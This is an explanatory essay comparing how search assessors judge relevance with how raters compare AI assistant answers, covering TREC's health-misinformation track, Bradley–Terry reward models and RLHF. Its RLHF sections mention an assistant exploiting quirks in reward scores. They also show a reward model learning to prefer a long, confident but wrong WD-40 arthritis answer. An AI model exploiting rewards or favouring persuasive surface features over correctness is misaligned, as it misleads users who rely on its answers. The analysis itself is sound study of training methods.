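# What human raters can verify in search relevance and in AI assistant answers

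## Two labelling tasks that train the same kind of model

Search engines and AI assistants both learn from people's opinions about which of two things is better. Search companies pay people to judge how well web pages match a query, then train a ranking model to put the better matches higher. AI companies pay people to compare answers to the same request, then train the assistant to write more answers like the ones those people chose. Below, an assessor is someone who judges documents for a search engine, and a rater is someone who scores or compares an assistant's answers.

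Models are often trained on search relevance judgements and on ratings of AI answers with the same mathematics, but the judgements themselves are less alike. An assessor can usually decide whether a page is about a subject by comparing the query with the page, without outside facts, tests or expertise. A rater deciding which of two AI answers is better often runs into a point of medicine, law or programming that neither answer settles. The rater still has to choose, and a model still learns from the choice, even when reading the answers isn't enough to tell which is better.

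### WD-40 and arthritis

Some people with arthritis rub WD-40, a lubricant for squeaky hinges, into their joints. In 2022 this folk remedy became a test item at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, prints the item in full. It has a question ("Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?"), a shorter query that a searcher might type ("WD-40 arthritis"), a few lines of background for the assessors, and an answer, "no", which the organisers took from a page on WD-40's British website. The competing teams ran their search systems over more than a billion web pages and did not see the answers until the evaluation was over.

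In its guidelines, TREC (2022) told assessors to imagine someone looking for the answer to a medical question, and to judge how useful each document was for answering it and which answer the document contained. For example, a post titled *Old wives tales and home remedies*, on the forum of the charity Versus Arthritis, recommends rubbing WD-40 into the hands and feet. An assessor given the question of whether WD-40 helps arthritis could make both judgments by reading the post, which is relevant to the question and answers yes.

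The post doesn't show whether the remedy works. Pharmacist's Letter, under the heading *WD-40 acts as a joint lubricant and pain reliever in arthritis*, describes the remedy as unproven and possibly harmful, because the petroleum distillates in WD-40 can irritate the skin and some people have reportedly developed a form of pneumonia after inhaling the mist. TREC's assessors did not have to know this, because the organisers had fixed the answer in advance. A page that answered yes counted as incorrect, and a very useful page with the wrong answer scored lowest, below pages of no use at all. Search evaluations mostly ask instead about topical relevance, that is, whether a document is about the subject of a request, regardless of whether its claims are true.

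Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether WD-40 helps arthritis, and a rater has to compare two answers. Answer A says in two sentences that there is no good evidence it helps and that the solvents can irritate the skin. Answer B is four times as long. It opens with sympathy about joint pain, explains how light oils reduce friction in a stiff joint, and gives a routine in numbered steps, starting with a patch test. Both answers are on topic, so the rater can't use topical relevance to choose between them. B is wrong, but the rater can't verify that from what is on the screen.

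A rater who knows about the remedy, or looks it up, will pick A. One who does neither may still pick A on a hunch that WD-40 does not belong on skin, or may pick B because it looks like more work went into it. Length, tone and numbered steps are surface features, properties that a rater can see without checking any of the content. WD-40 is an easy case because most people will suspect that something is wrong. If the question were about how two prescription drugs interact, a rater who didn't know the answer or look it up would not have even a hunch.

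### From a choice to a score

Both tasks can produce preference labels, which record that somebody judged one of two items better than the other. Raters produce these labels directly, but in search they can also be derived from grades. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network for ordering search results that commercial search engines such as Microsoft's Bing later used. The data covered 17,004 queries, and for each query people had graded one or more of the returned pages from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one). Two pages with different grades for the same query formed a pair, with the higher-graded page labelled as preferred. The training set contained about 3.5 million pairs.

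OpenAI used a similar shortcut for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its raters ranked four to nine answers to the same request by quality. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

The model that learns from these pairs gives every item a single number, its score s. A formula then turns two scores into a prediction about which item a person would prefer:

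P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of an answer's worth.

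Training means adjusting the model until the labels that people actually gave become as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is for each pair

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser) = log(1 + exp(−(s_winner − s_loser)))

Suppose a half-trained model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, the strength of the push depends on one minus the probability the model gave the winner, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the model therefore moves it nearly three times as far here as a label that confirms it. This is sensible when the labels are right, but when the model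 has a pair right and the rater has it wrong, the wrong label has more effect than a correct one would.

Burges and colleagues wrote the formula in a slightly different but equivalent form. They found Bradley and Terry's assumptions too restrictive, because no set of underlying strengths can reproduce a ranking that is completely certain, but *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) describes RankNet's probability as the Bradley–Terry model. For assistants, Lambert (2025) derives the same probability and the same loss in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for learning from pairs of answers. In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) treat the training of assistants as a search-ranking problem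 and call the scores of the answers "relevance scores". None of this shows that the builders of assistants took their method from search engineers. Both groups could have drawn on the same statistics independently, and the comparison here does not depend on which happened.

### From scores to an assistant

A model that scores an assistant's answers in this way is a reward model. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference labels and train the reward model on them. Finally, the assistant answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant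 to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model limits how much the assistant can exploit quirks in the scores.

No rater takes part in that last step. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 requests, then ran the reinforcement learning on another 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, and it can only apply the patterns it learned from the labels. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result, developers also train directly on whether the answer passes the check. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly contributes to style and to meeting preferences that are hard to quantify.

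### What the formula leaves out

The loss for each pair is computed from the request, the two items and which item the rater preferred. It doesn't include the rater's reason or whether the rater looked anything up.

Much of the detail in raters' judgments is lost before the formula is applied. Lambert describes early projects that let raters express a preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, and then kept only which answer they preferred. OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT raters to mark ties, then dropped the ties from training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and to reverse that order for the final evaluation. A conscientious rater who knew all about WD-40 might have chosen B under the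 first instruction and A under the second, and the record would have had the same form both times.

In search, Burges and colleagues had too few clear examples of bad pages, so they added random ungraded pages and treated them as poor matches, although they knew that some might be highly relevant. The training loss gave pairs the same weight whether or not an assessor had read the page treated as worse.

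The labels do not record why raters chose an answer. If 100 raters compare the two WD-40 answers and 73 choose A, a model that fits this result will score A about 1 higher than B. All 100 may have looked the remedy up, with 27 still preferring B. Or 46 may have known that the remedy is unproven and chosen A, while the other 54 guessed and split evenly. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. Agreement, meaning how often different people give the same label, does not distinguish them either. OpenAI's training raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, which could reflect shared knowledge or shared habits. Real training data provide even less information, because a given pair of answers typically gets a single comparison and the model has to infer the rest from similar pairs.

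Language models sometimes make the right judgement for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Of the choices that matched the human label, 20 to 30 per cent came with a flawed critique, meaning one that did not match what human critics had written. In one case, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model judged both answers factually correct and chose the better organised one. The human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. On mathematics problems, the models almost never reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are many possible wrong answers, while a random choice between two options is right half the time. The study did not measure human raters, but a person guessing between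 two answers would also be right half the time. The results for models also matter in themselves, because AI judges often produce preference data, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes as noisy.

A reasonable defence of all this is that guesses cancel out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions under which that would hold. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer seems higher. The difference between a rater's biases towards the two answers is random, independent from one comparison to the next, and as likely to favour one answer as the other. If that difference also follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions,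 a rater who overrates B only adds noise, because another rater overrates A. Pure guessing shrinks the gap between the scores, but the better answer still scores higher.

The defence fails if the raters who cannot check the answers tend to err in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident but wrong answer. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 raters know about WD-40. The other 80 go by appearances, and three in four of them choose B, the longer and friendlier answer. A then gets 40 votes and B gets 60. A model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.4 above A, and an assistant trained on its scores learns to recommend the hinge oil. Hiring more raters of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not correct the error.

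## How an assessor checks relevance by reading

Search assessors seldom have to guess as those 80 raters did. They judge whether a document is about a subject, and at TREC the assessor has usually chosen the subject. Under the procedure TREC adopted in 1994, as described by Banks, Over and Zhang, the assessors were retired information analysts who each proposed ten subjects and searched the collection to see how much there was on each. The organisers then picked fifty. According to Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*, in 1995 they also rejected subjects that seemed ambiguous. Some of the requests that people would have disagreed about most were therefore left out of the evaluation.

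### Oil near the Falklands

TREC calls a written-out request a topic. The lecture slides *Test Collections* reproduce Topic 351, which is titled "Falkland petroleum exploration". The title is followed by a one-sentence description, which is a request for the information available on petroleum exploration in the South Atlantic near the Falkland Islands. A narrative then gives the criteria for relevance. Any document discussing petroleum exploration in that area is relevant, but documents discussing petroleum exploration in continental South America are not.

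A newspaper report about a company drilling test wells north of the islands is relevant. A report on drilling in Patagonia, on the Argentine mainland, uses much the same vocabulary, and someone who had only the topic title might accept it as useful background, but the narrative excludes it. A long article about sheep farming on the islands, with one paragraph on a seismic survey for oil, is relevant under a general TREC rule. NIST's *Data* (2000) defines a document as relevant if someone writing a report on the subject would use information from it, and a single usable passage is enough, however short.

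The assessor can judge all three cases by reading the topic and the article, without knowing whether there is oil under the South Atlantic. If the company in the first report announces a find that later proves worthless, the report is still relevant.

Even with the narrative, some cases are unclear, for example whether an exploration block halfway between the islands and the Argentine coast counts as "near" the Falklands. The assessor decides these cases and, having usually written the topic, is in effect stating what the request meant. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) describes topics as the key means of reducing ambiguity and keeping judgements consistent, and warns that language models used as judges have more room for interpretation when they get only a query.

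Soboroff (2024) points out in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that an assessor applying TREC's definition is predicting what would go into a report that nobody writes. He still considers the prediction well informed, because the assessor has read the document and has often written the request.

### Pools and grades

No one can read a whole collection for every topic, so assessors read a pool. The organisers build it by taking the top of each competing system's ranked list, typically the first 100 documents, and removing the duplicates. At TREC-4 this could have produced 7,300 documents per topic, but the systems found many of the same ones, so the average pool held 1,711. The assessors judged 130 of them relevant.

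Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, which is sometimes wrong. When assessors at TREC-3 read the next 100 documents from each list, they found a median of 30 additional relevant documents per topic. Harman thought this acceptable because it came to about one extra relevant document per list.

Assessors read the pool in an order unrelated to the systems' rankings, so they can't judge a document more leniently because a well-known system put it first. In the pooling diagram in Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, the documents are sorted by number. For *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a test collection of Chinese technical documents, the organisers shuffled them. According to Soboroff, the work takes six contractors two to four weeks in a typical TREC evaluation.

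For years TREC used only two values, relevant and not relevant, so the sheep-farming article would count as much as a full account of the drilling. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes a 2002 study by Sormunen in which nine master's students regraded 5,271 TREC documents on a four-point scale. Of the documents TREC had marked relevant, they judged a quarter not relevant and another 36 per cent only marginally relevant. Of those it had marked not relevant, they judged only 1 per cent relevant.

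Newer evaluations often use four grades from the start. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) defined most of the grades by where the information would appear in the imagined report. "Very valuable" information would appear in the lead paragraph and "somewhat valuable" information somewhere in the text. "Not that valuable" information would appear in a footnote at best, or would only repeat what the topic already stated. "Not relevant" meant no information on the topic. The assessor still decides by reading, but has to draw three boundaries instead of one. *NeuCLIRTech* replaced the imagined report with the background or related-work section of a scientific paper.

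### Two people, the same documents

Assessors can read the same documents and disagree about which are relevant. Such disagreement ended the first attempt to compare search systems, in the 1950s. According to Saracevic, two organisations indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests and judged the results separately. Each then reconsidered the documents that the other had accepted, after which their agreement was 30.9 per cent. Since then, evaluations have generally relied on one judge per request.

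Figures for agreement between assessors depend heavily on what one counts. The usual measure is overlap. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), an account of an evaluation with student assessors, defines it as the number of documents that all the assessors marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them marked relevant. Suppose two assessors read 100 documents and each marks ten as relevant, with five in common. Together they marked 15 documents, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Yet they agreed on 90 of the 100 documents, the five they both marked relevant and the 85 they both rejected.

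With real data, the gap between percentage agreement and overlap can be much wider. Lawrie and colleagues had a second assessor regrade the pools for some of their topics. On the Persian news articles, if the top two grades count as relevant, the two assessors gave the same judgement on 98 per cent of 5,969 documents. But at least one of them marked 126 documents relevant, and both marked only 11 of those relevant, an overlap of 0.09. The results of the TREC-4 retest also look better or worse depending on the measure. Harman reported 88 per cent agreement between the original assessor and either of two others, and called the level of agreement remarkably high. *Overview of EIREX 2010* gives overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.49 for the same conference's topics.

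Search researchers care about these disagreements mainly because they might change the system ranking, the order in which an evaluation places the competing systems. To compare two rankings they use Kendall's tau. In the notation of *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023),

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of systems, P the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, and Q the number of pairs that swap. Take four systems that one assessor's judgements place in the order A, B, C, D and another's in the order A, C, B, D. There are six pairs, and only B and C have swapped, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. A tau of 0.9 means that about one pair in 20 has swapped.

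Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, made the best-known test of this kind. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated it on newer material and set the results beside the older studies:

| Study | What people judged | Grades | Overlap | Kendall's tau |
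|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton (1968) | 1,268 abstracts on library and information science, 48 requests | 2 | 0.30 | not given |
| Burgin (1992) | 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis, 100 requests | 2 | 0.49 | not given |
| Voorhees | TREC news articles | 2 | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues | Short web passages, 43 requests | 4 | 0.15 | 0.897 |

Lesk and Salton had eight people judge abstracts against requests the judges had written themselves, and then against six requests written by others. Three search methods ranked in the same order whichever judgements Lesk and Salton used. Burgin compared four sets of judgements, from groups ranging from researchers to a medical bibliographer, and found no noticeable difference in average search performance.

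For TREC-4, two extra assessors rejudged up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents per topic. Each topic then had three sets of judgments, and Voorhees could build a huge number of equally legitimate answer keys by picking one set for each topic. She ranked the systems by different keys, and NIST reports a mean tau of 0.938 between the resulting rankings, slightly higher than the figure in the table. In a further experiment, University of Waterloo assessors judged more than 13,000 documents for TREC-6, and the rankings again stayed largely the same.

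Parry and colleagues had reason to expect worse results, because they used the 2019 Deep Learning track, a TREC evaluation whose requests were real Bing queries with no description or narrative. Eight academics who work on search regraded the passages, two to a query. They knew that TREC had already graded the passages but did not see the grades. Including the original assessor's, each query then had three sets of grades, and the team ranked the systems under 10,000 random mixtures of these sets.

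Much of the drop to their overlap of 0.15 comes from the four-grade scale. They define overlap as common judgements divided by all judgements, and a judgement is common only if all three people pick the same grade. When the team reduced the four grades to two, overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. The older figures are also uncertain. Saracevic gives 40 per cent for Burgin, where the table has 0.49, and 30 and 33 per cent for the two experiments by Voorhees. We can tell from these figures that assessors often disagree, but not whether they disagree more than they used to.

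In the new study, the two academics assigned to a query gave the same grade 42 to 63 per cent of the time. They and the original TREC assessor all gave the same grade only 11 to 19 per cent of the time. Adding a third judge always lowers overlap, but Parry and colleagues suspect that the setting in which people judge also matters. The academics may have agreed partly because they shared a view of the task.

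### What the disagreements are about

The academics also wrote down what they thought each searcher wanted. One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty speaking caused by poor muscle control). One annotator imagined the brother or sister of someone with cerebral palsy, trying to understand what to expect. The other imagined a searcher in a medical setting who already knew the terms and needed only the connection between specific types of dysarthria and cerebral palsy. Almost every passage was non-relevant for that second searcher. The annotators' agreement on this query was 0.06 as measured by kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

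The query "is cdg airport in main paris" did hardly better, at 0.08, though its subject, Charles de Gaulle airport, is not technical. Both annotators reserved the top grade for passages that gave the distance or travel time to Paris succinctly, but they disagreed about the lower grades. One gave some credit for costs and other details of the journey and rejected most of the pool for having none, while the other accepted passages that said only that the airport is near Paris.

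Both pairs agreed on what the passages contained. In one pair, both annotators could see that a passage placed the airport near Paris, but they disagreed about whether the searcher would find it useful. The searcher could have settled that, but the person with arthritis could not tell a rater whether WD-40 works. In this sense, assessors can check relevance by reading even when they often disagree, because each has everything needed to decide, though the request allows more than one decision.

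Relevance can be harder to check when two different answers can both be right. This is more of a problem for bare queries than for a topic like 351, where the narrative excludes Patagonia for everyone. Still, narratives may help less than TREC's practice implies. In a very small test, Parry and colleagues gave annotators fixed narratives for three queries, and agreement still depended more on how ambiguous the query was than on which narrative the annotators had.

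Other disagreements are about where one grade ends and the next begins. In the 2022 evaluation, 87 per cent of the differences between the two assessors for Persian were between "not that valuable" and "not relevant", compared with 66 per cent for Russian and 41 per cent for Chinese. Lawrie and colleagues merged those two grades when they scored the systems. Outright reversals are rare. Parry and colleagues found nine passages that had gone from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Some of these referred to their subject only as "it" or "they", for example in response to the query "do goldfish grow", and annotators disagreed about whether a passage had to make sense by itself.

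### Why the rankings hold

Suppose one assessor finds six relevant documents in system X's first ten results and four in system Y's. A stricter assessor rejects half of those in each list, so the scores fall to three and two, but X is still ahead. X would lose its lead only if the second assessor were harder on X's documents than on Y's, and on enough topics to shift the average. Voorhees therefore treats only the comparison between systems as meaningful, not the absolute scores.

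An assessor who reads "near the Falklands" narrowly, or wants travel times for the airport, has no particular reason to be harder on one system than another. Over 50 topics and several assessors, these preferences mostly cancel out. Disagreement also matters less because, according to Lesk and Salton, people disagreed mainly about documents the systems had ranked low, which count least in most scores.

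Some sets of labels do rank systems wrongly. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the assessors' judgements by labelling randomly chosen documents from the pool as relevant, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random labels favoured systems that returned the same documents as the others, whereas the best systems stood out by finding relevant documents that the others had missed. Even random labels therefore had a consistent bias, which was enough to overturn the ranking, much as a shared liking for long answers overturned the vote on WD-40.

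The stability has limits even when the judgements are careful. It holds for averages, but Burgin found many noticeable differences on individual queries. It can also depend on how relevant a page must be to count. Saracevic notes a study of web search in which the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not those best at finding relevant pages in general. Rankings are also less stable when agreement is very poor and there are few topics. With the second assessor's grades for Persian, on eight topics, tau fell to 0.65, which means that more than one in six pairs of systems changed places. For Chinese, where the assessors agreed much better, tau was 0.83.

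Parry and colleagues found a newer weakness. Their overall tau was high, but some modern systems ranked lower under the new judgements. Models that grade several passages together generally lost places, and so did GPT-4o when it reordered the results of an older keyword search. The team worries that researchers have tuned systems against the same 2019 judgements for so long that some now fit the opinions of the original assessors. If so, the errors no longer cancel, because the judgements favour the systems tuned to them.

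The evidence for that explanation is mixed. For GPT-4o, the team think the most likely cause is that such models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often gained places. However, a separate result supports the team's caution. They scored the academics' combined grades against the original judgements, as if the grades came from a search system, and got about 0.81 out of 1. The best systems they considered had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting one assessor's opinions better than other competent people can, which is not obviously an improvement in search.

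### When the assessor has to read up

Assessors sometimes need background knowledge beyond what the request and the document provide. Parry and colleagues let their annotators look up topics freely because some queries, medical ones in particular, required specialist knowledge. Everyday queries could also be hard to judge. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or to the film of that name, and annotators from outside the United States struggled with queries that assumed American knowledge.

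Someone who doesn't know the word "dysarthria" can't tell which passages list types of it. Looking the word up takes a minute and is much less work than checking whether a passage is right about how cerebral palsy affects speech. Deeper expertise also helps, up to a point. In a 1967 study that Saracevic describes, 153 people judged 16 documents on diabetes for their relevance to a real research project. Medical researchers agreed with one another 58 per cent of the time, and medical librarians who did no searching agreed 40 per cent of the time.

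## Correctness, credibility and clicks in web search

TREC's Health Misinformation track ran from 2019 to 2022 and produced the WD-40 item. It treated pages with wrong answers as harmful, not just irrelevant, so someone had to determine which pages were wrong.

### Ice on a burn

One topic from 2021 was the question "Should I apply ice to a burn?" *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, 2021) explains that the organisers again settled the answer themselves. They relied on a page from UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, and recorded ice as unhelpful. They settled 49 other questions about treatments in the same way. Of the 50 answers, half were "helpful" and half "unhelpful".

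TREC (2021) states in its guidelines that "assessors do not judge correctness of documents". For each page, assessors recorded how useful it would seem to a searcher who did not know the answer, and whether it supported the treatment, advised against it or did neither. They also graded its credibility. A page that recommends ice counts as very useful because it addresses the question directly. TREC wanted it marked that way on the grounds that misinformation does harm when searchers mistake it for useful information.

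An assessor can tell whether a page recommends ice by reading it. The organisers then compared the assessor's judgement with their own answer on whether the treatment helps. A page was correct if it supported a helpful treatment or advised against an unhelpful one, and incorrect if it did the opposite. They scored every page from −3 to 12. A hospital page that warns against ice would get 12, and a page about cooling burns under the tap that never mentions ice would get between 1 and 6, depending on its usefulness and credibility. Useless pages got 0, and pages that recommended ice got −1, −2 or −3.

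With this division of labour, if medical opinion on ice changed, the organisers could change one entry and recalculate the label of every page on the topic without further work from the assessors. They couldn't do this with bare preference labels.

The labels are reliable only if the organisers' answer is right. That answer is based on one web page per topic, and each topic carries a warning not to base medical decisions on it. If the answer is wrong, every correct page on the topic counts as harmful. Pages are also judged only on their answer to the question, so one that advises against ice but recommends butter would pass as correct. The method depends on yes-or-no questions about a single treatment, where one lookup covers every page in the pool. An assistant's answer may contain a dozen claims, each needing its own lookup.

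### Useful pages with wrong answers

To score a search system, the organisers built two ideal lists for each topic. The helpful list contains every page with a value above zero, best first, and the harmful list every page below zero, worst first. A measure called compatibility shows how similar a system's ranking is to one of these lists. It is based on their overlap at every depth, with the most weight on the top places. Suppose the helpful list begins A, B, C and a system returns B, X, A. The lists share no page at depth one, one page of two at depth two, and two of three at depth three. Pages with equal values go in whichever order best matches the system's ranking. A good system has high compatibility with the helpful list and low with the harmful one.

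Seven groups submitted 71 rankings, known as runs. One run, watrrfall, came from a University of Waterloo group that trained classifiers on the results of other searches, including Google's, and merged the classifiers' rankings. NIST's *Results* give it a usefulness score of 0.3858, or about 39 per cent of the maximum. The score, nDCG, is a standard measure that adds up the usefulness grades of the returned pages, giving less weight to pages lower in the ranking, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering. Assessors could assign all of these grades without knowing any of the answers.

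Its helpful compatibility was 0.0540 and its harmful compatibility was 0.0960. The difference, −0.042, was the lowest of all 71 runs. Its first ten results averaged about 1.4 useful pages with the correct answer and 1.8 pages with the wrong one.

The usefulness score gave no warning of this. Some runs with much lower scores did better on correctness:

| Run | How it ranked pages | Usefulness (nDCG) | Helpful | Harmful |
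|---|---|---|---|---|
| baselineBM25 | By matching the words of the query | 0.582 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| WatSAE-BM25 | The same, within a selected set of health pages | 0.243 | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| watrrfall | By merging the output of trained classifiers | 0.386 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| WatSMC-Correct | People who had the answers searched for correct pages | 0.493 | 0.264 | 0.055 |

The helpful and harmful scores aren't quite on the same scale, because a system has twelve levels to put in order on the helpful list and only three on the harmful one. The baseline, for example, has a higher harmful score than helpful score, even though its top ten had slightly more correct than incorrect pages. It is therefore safer to compare different systems on the same score than to compare one system's two scores. For watrrfall, the count of pages in the top ten is consistent with the compatibility scores.

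In the mt5 run, a language model reordered the results of a word-matching search. Helpful compatibility rose from the baseline's 0.122 to 0.195, but harmful compatibility also rose, from 0.144 to 0.153. The model was better at finding pages that addressed the question, including those that answered it wrongly. The same group then reworded the questions by hand to fit the organisers' answers and reranked pages by the position they took. Its best run scored 0.297 for helpful compatibility and 0.038 for harmful, though most of that gain probably came from knowing the answers.

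In 2022 the organisers added a separate task in which systems predicted the answers. Clarke and colleagues report that gpt3b, a run named after OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, got 43 of the 50 questions right. It endorsed one of the 25 treatments that the organisers considered unhelpful and rejected six of the 25 they considered helpful. The same group's best search run, which had no human help on the answers, reached 0.350 for helpful compatibility and 0.089 for harmful. Systems therefore didn't need a person to tell them which answers were true, but they did need a source other than the assessors' reading.

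### Judging credibility from the page

In the 2021 evaluation, credibility was the judgement that assessors could not settle by reading, and TREC made it harder by telling them not to click links or research a page's claims. They could look at the page's web address, but otherwise had to judge from the document and its source.

TREC told assessors that a credible page might name an author with medical qualifications, come from a hospital, a government department or a newspaper with a wide circulation, or cite medical publications. Assessors also had to consider how well written, researched and organised the page was. Advertisements, personal blogs and forum posts belonged at the low end. Under these criteria, the forum post recommending WD-40 rightly gets a low grade, but so does a forum post in which a nurse correctly warns against putting ice on a burn.

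Most of these are surface features, although some are better evidence than others. A hospital has more to lose from bad advice than an anonymous blogger, while a tidy layout takes almost no effort. The run restricted to selected health pages gives some idea of how much the source matters. Its top ten results held about 3.1 correct pages on average, the same as the baseline's, but 2.1 incorrect pages instead of 2.9, a drop of roughly a quarter. The restriction also cut the usefulness score by more than half, since many useful pages lay outside the selection.

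The guidelines are not entirely consistent about correctness. TREC told assessors not to judge it, but allowed their opinion of a page's correctness to count towards its credibility, and listed claims that contradict well-known medical consensus as a reason for a low grade. An assessor who has always put ice on burns might therefore mark down a hospital page that warns against it.

The organisers protected their results from this by how they combined the grades. Higher credibility raised the value of a correct page and lowered that of an incorrect one, so a wrong page of excellent credibility got −3, the worst value on the scale. A rater who chose between answers by the same signs would probably put that page near the top. The organisers could penalise convincing errors most because they had recorded each page's stance and credibility separately.

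Grading credibility also took a lot of work. NIST's assessors read only the top 20 pages of each run and still finished just 35 of the 50 topics. The organisers suspected this was partly because of the three-level credibility scale, along with web pages that were hard to read as plain text and a definition of usefulness that was too broad. For 2022 they dropped the credibility grade and instead had assessors pick up to ten preferred pages per topic, mostly from those already marked very useful and correct. Assessors could still favour polished writing, but mostly only when choosing between pages with the right answer.

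### Google's two ratings

TREC took several of its ideas about credibility from the manual that Google gives its own assessors, whom it calls raters. Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) puts their number at about 16,000, all on contract. They give two main ratings. For Needs Met, the assessor considers a query and a result and grades how well the result serves the person searching, in five steps from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet". For Page Quality, the assessor gets a web address and a form for observations, but no query, according to Google's *General Guidelines* (2025). The assessor works out what the page is for and whether it could cause harm, then rates how well it achieves its purpose.

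Keeping the two ratings separate distinguishes two kinds of failing. An excellent page on diabetes does not help somebody with a burn, and a page specifically about burns may belong to a shop selling a false cure. An assessor can see the first failing by comparing the query with the page, but usually has to investigate to find the second. Google and TREC made opposite choices about such investigation.

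Google requires assessors to research the website's reputation for every Page Quality task, and the writer's reputation too if someone else wrote the content. If independent sources contradict what a site claims about itself, assessors must believe the independent sources. Google requires this research because "content may look great on the surface" and still be part of a scam. It also warns that harmful pages can imitate scientific papers, and that assessors need to check pages on government or university sites for harm like any others.

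Assessors should also spend a few minutes examining the content itself for effort, originality and skill. On informational pages they consider accuracy, which for medical advice means agreement with well-established expert consensus. Assessors can look up a consensus, so this standard is easier to apply than asking whether the advice is true. But most of what they can find out in a few minutes is about who is speaking. They still judge effort largely by impression, and the long WD-40 answer was attractive because it gave an impression of effort.

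Publishers know about these criteria. In October 2026 Google updated its help page for website owners to explain how its assessors review a page's main content, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*. A publisher who reads this explanation may do better research, or may just add an author biography and a list of references.

No single rating can move a page up or down in Google's results, which protects individual pages from careless assessors. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes tests in which assessors see results from the current search engine beside results from a proposed version. Their ratings measure whether the proposed version is better and supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving the system. These tests give less protection against a preference that most assessors share,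 such as one for well-presented pages, because assessors would then rate a version that favours those pages as better.

### Clicks made before reading

Search companies can also get preference labels without paying anyone to judge. When a searcher skips the first two results and clicks the third, the click suggests that the third is better than either of the two skipped. In 2002 Thorsten Joachims trained RankSVM, an early model for ordering search results, on pairs of results labeled this way. It learns from them much as RankNet does, but with a different loss.

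A person clicking has one advantage over an assessor, which is knowing what the search was for. The disadvantage is that they haven't read the page yet. They choose from a caption, which consists of a title, a short summary and a web address. Wang and Pregibon (2010), in *User browsing models*, split the click rate accordingly:

click rate = P(searcher looks at the result) × P(searcher clicks, having looked)

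They call the second factor perceived relevance. Suppose two pages are equally relevant and equally prominent, and 60 per cent of searchers look at each. Of those who look, 20 per cent click the page with a dull title and 30 per cent click the one with a lively title. In a thousand searches, the first page gets 120 clicks and the second gets 180. A model trained on those clicks will score the second page higher, although only the titles differ.

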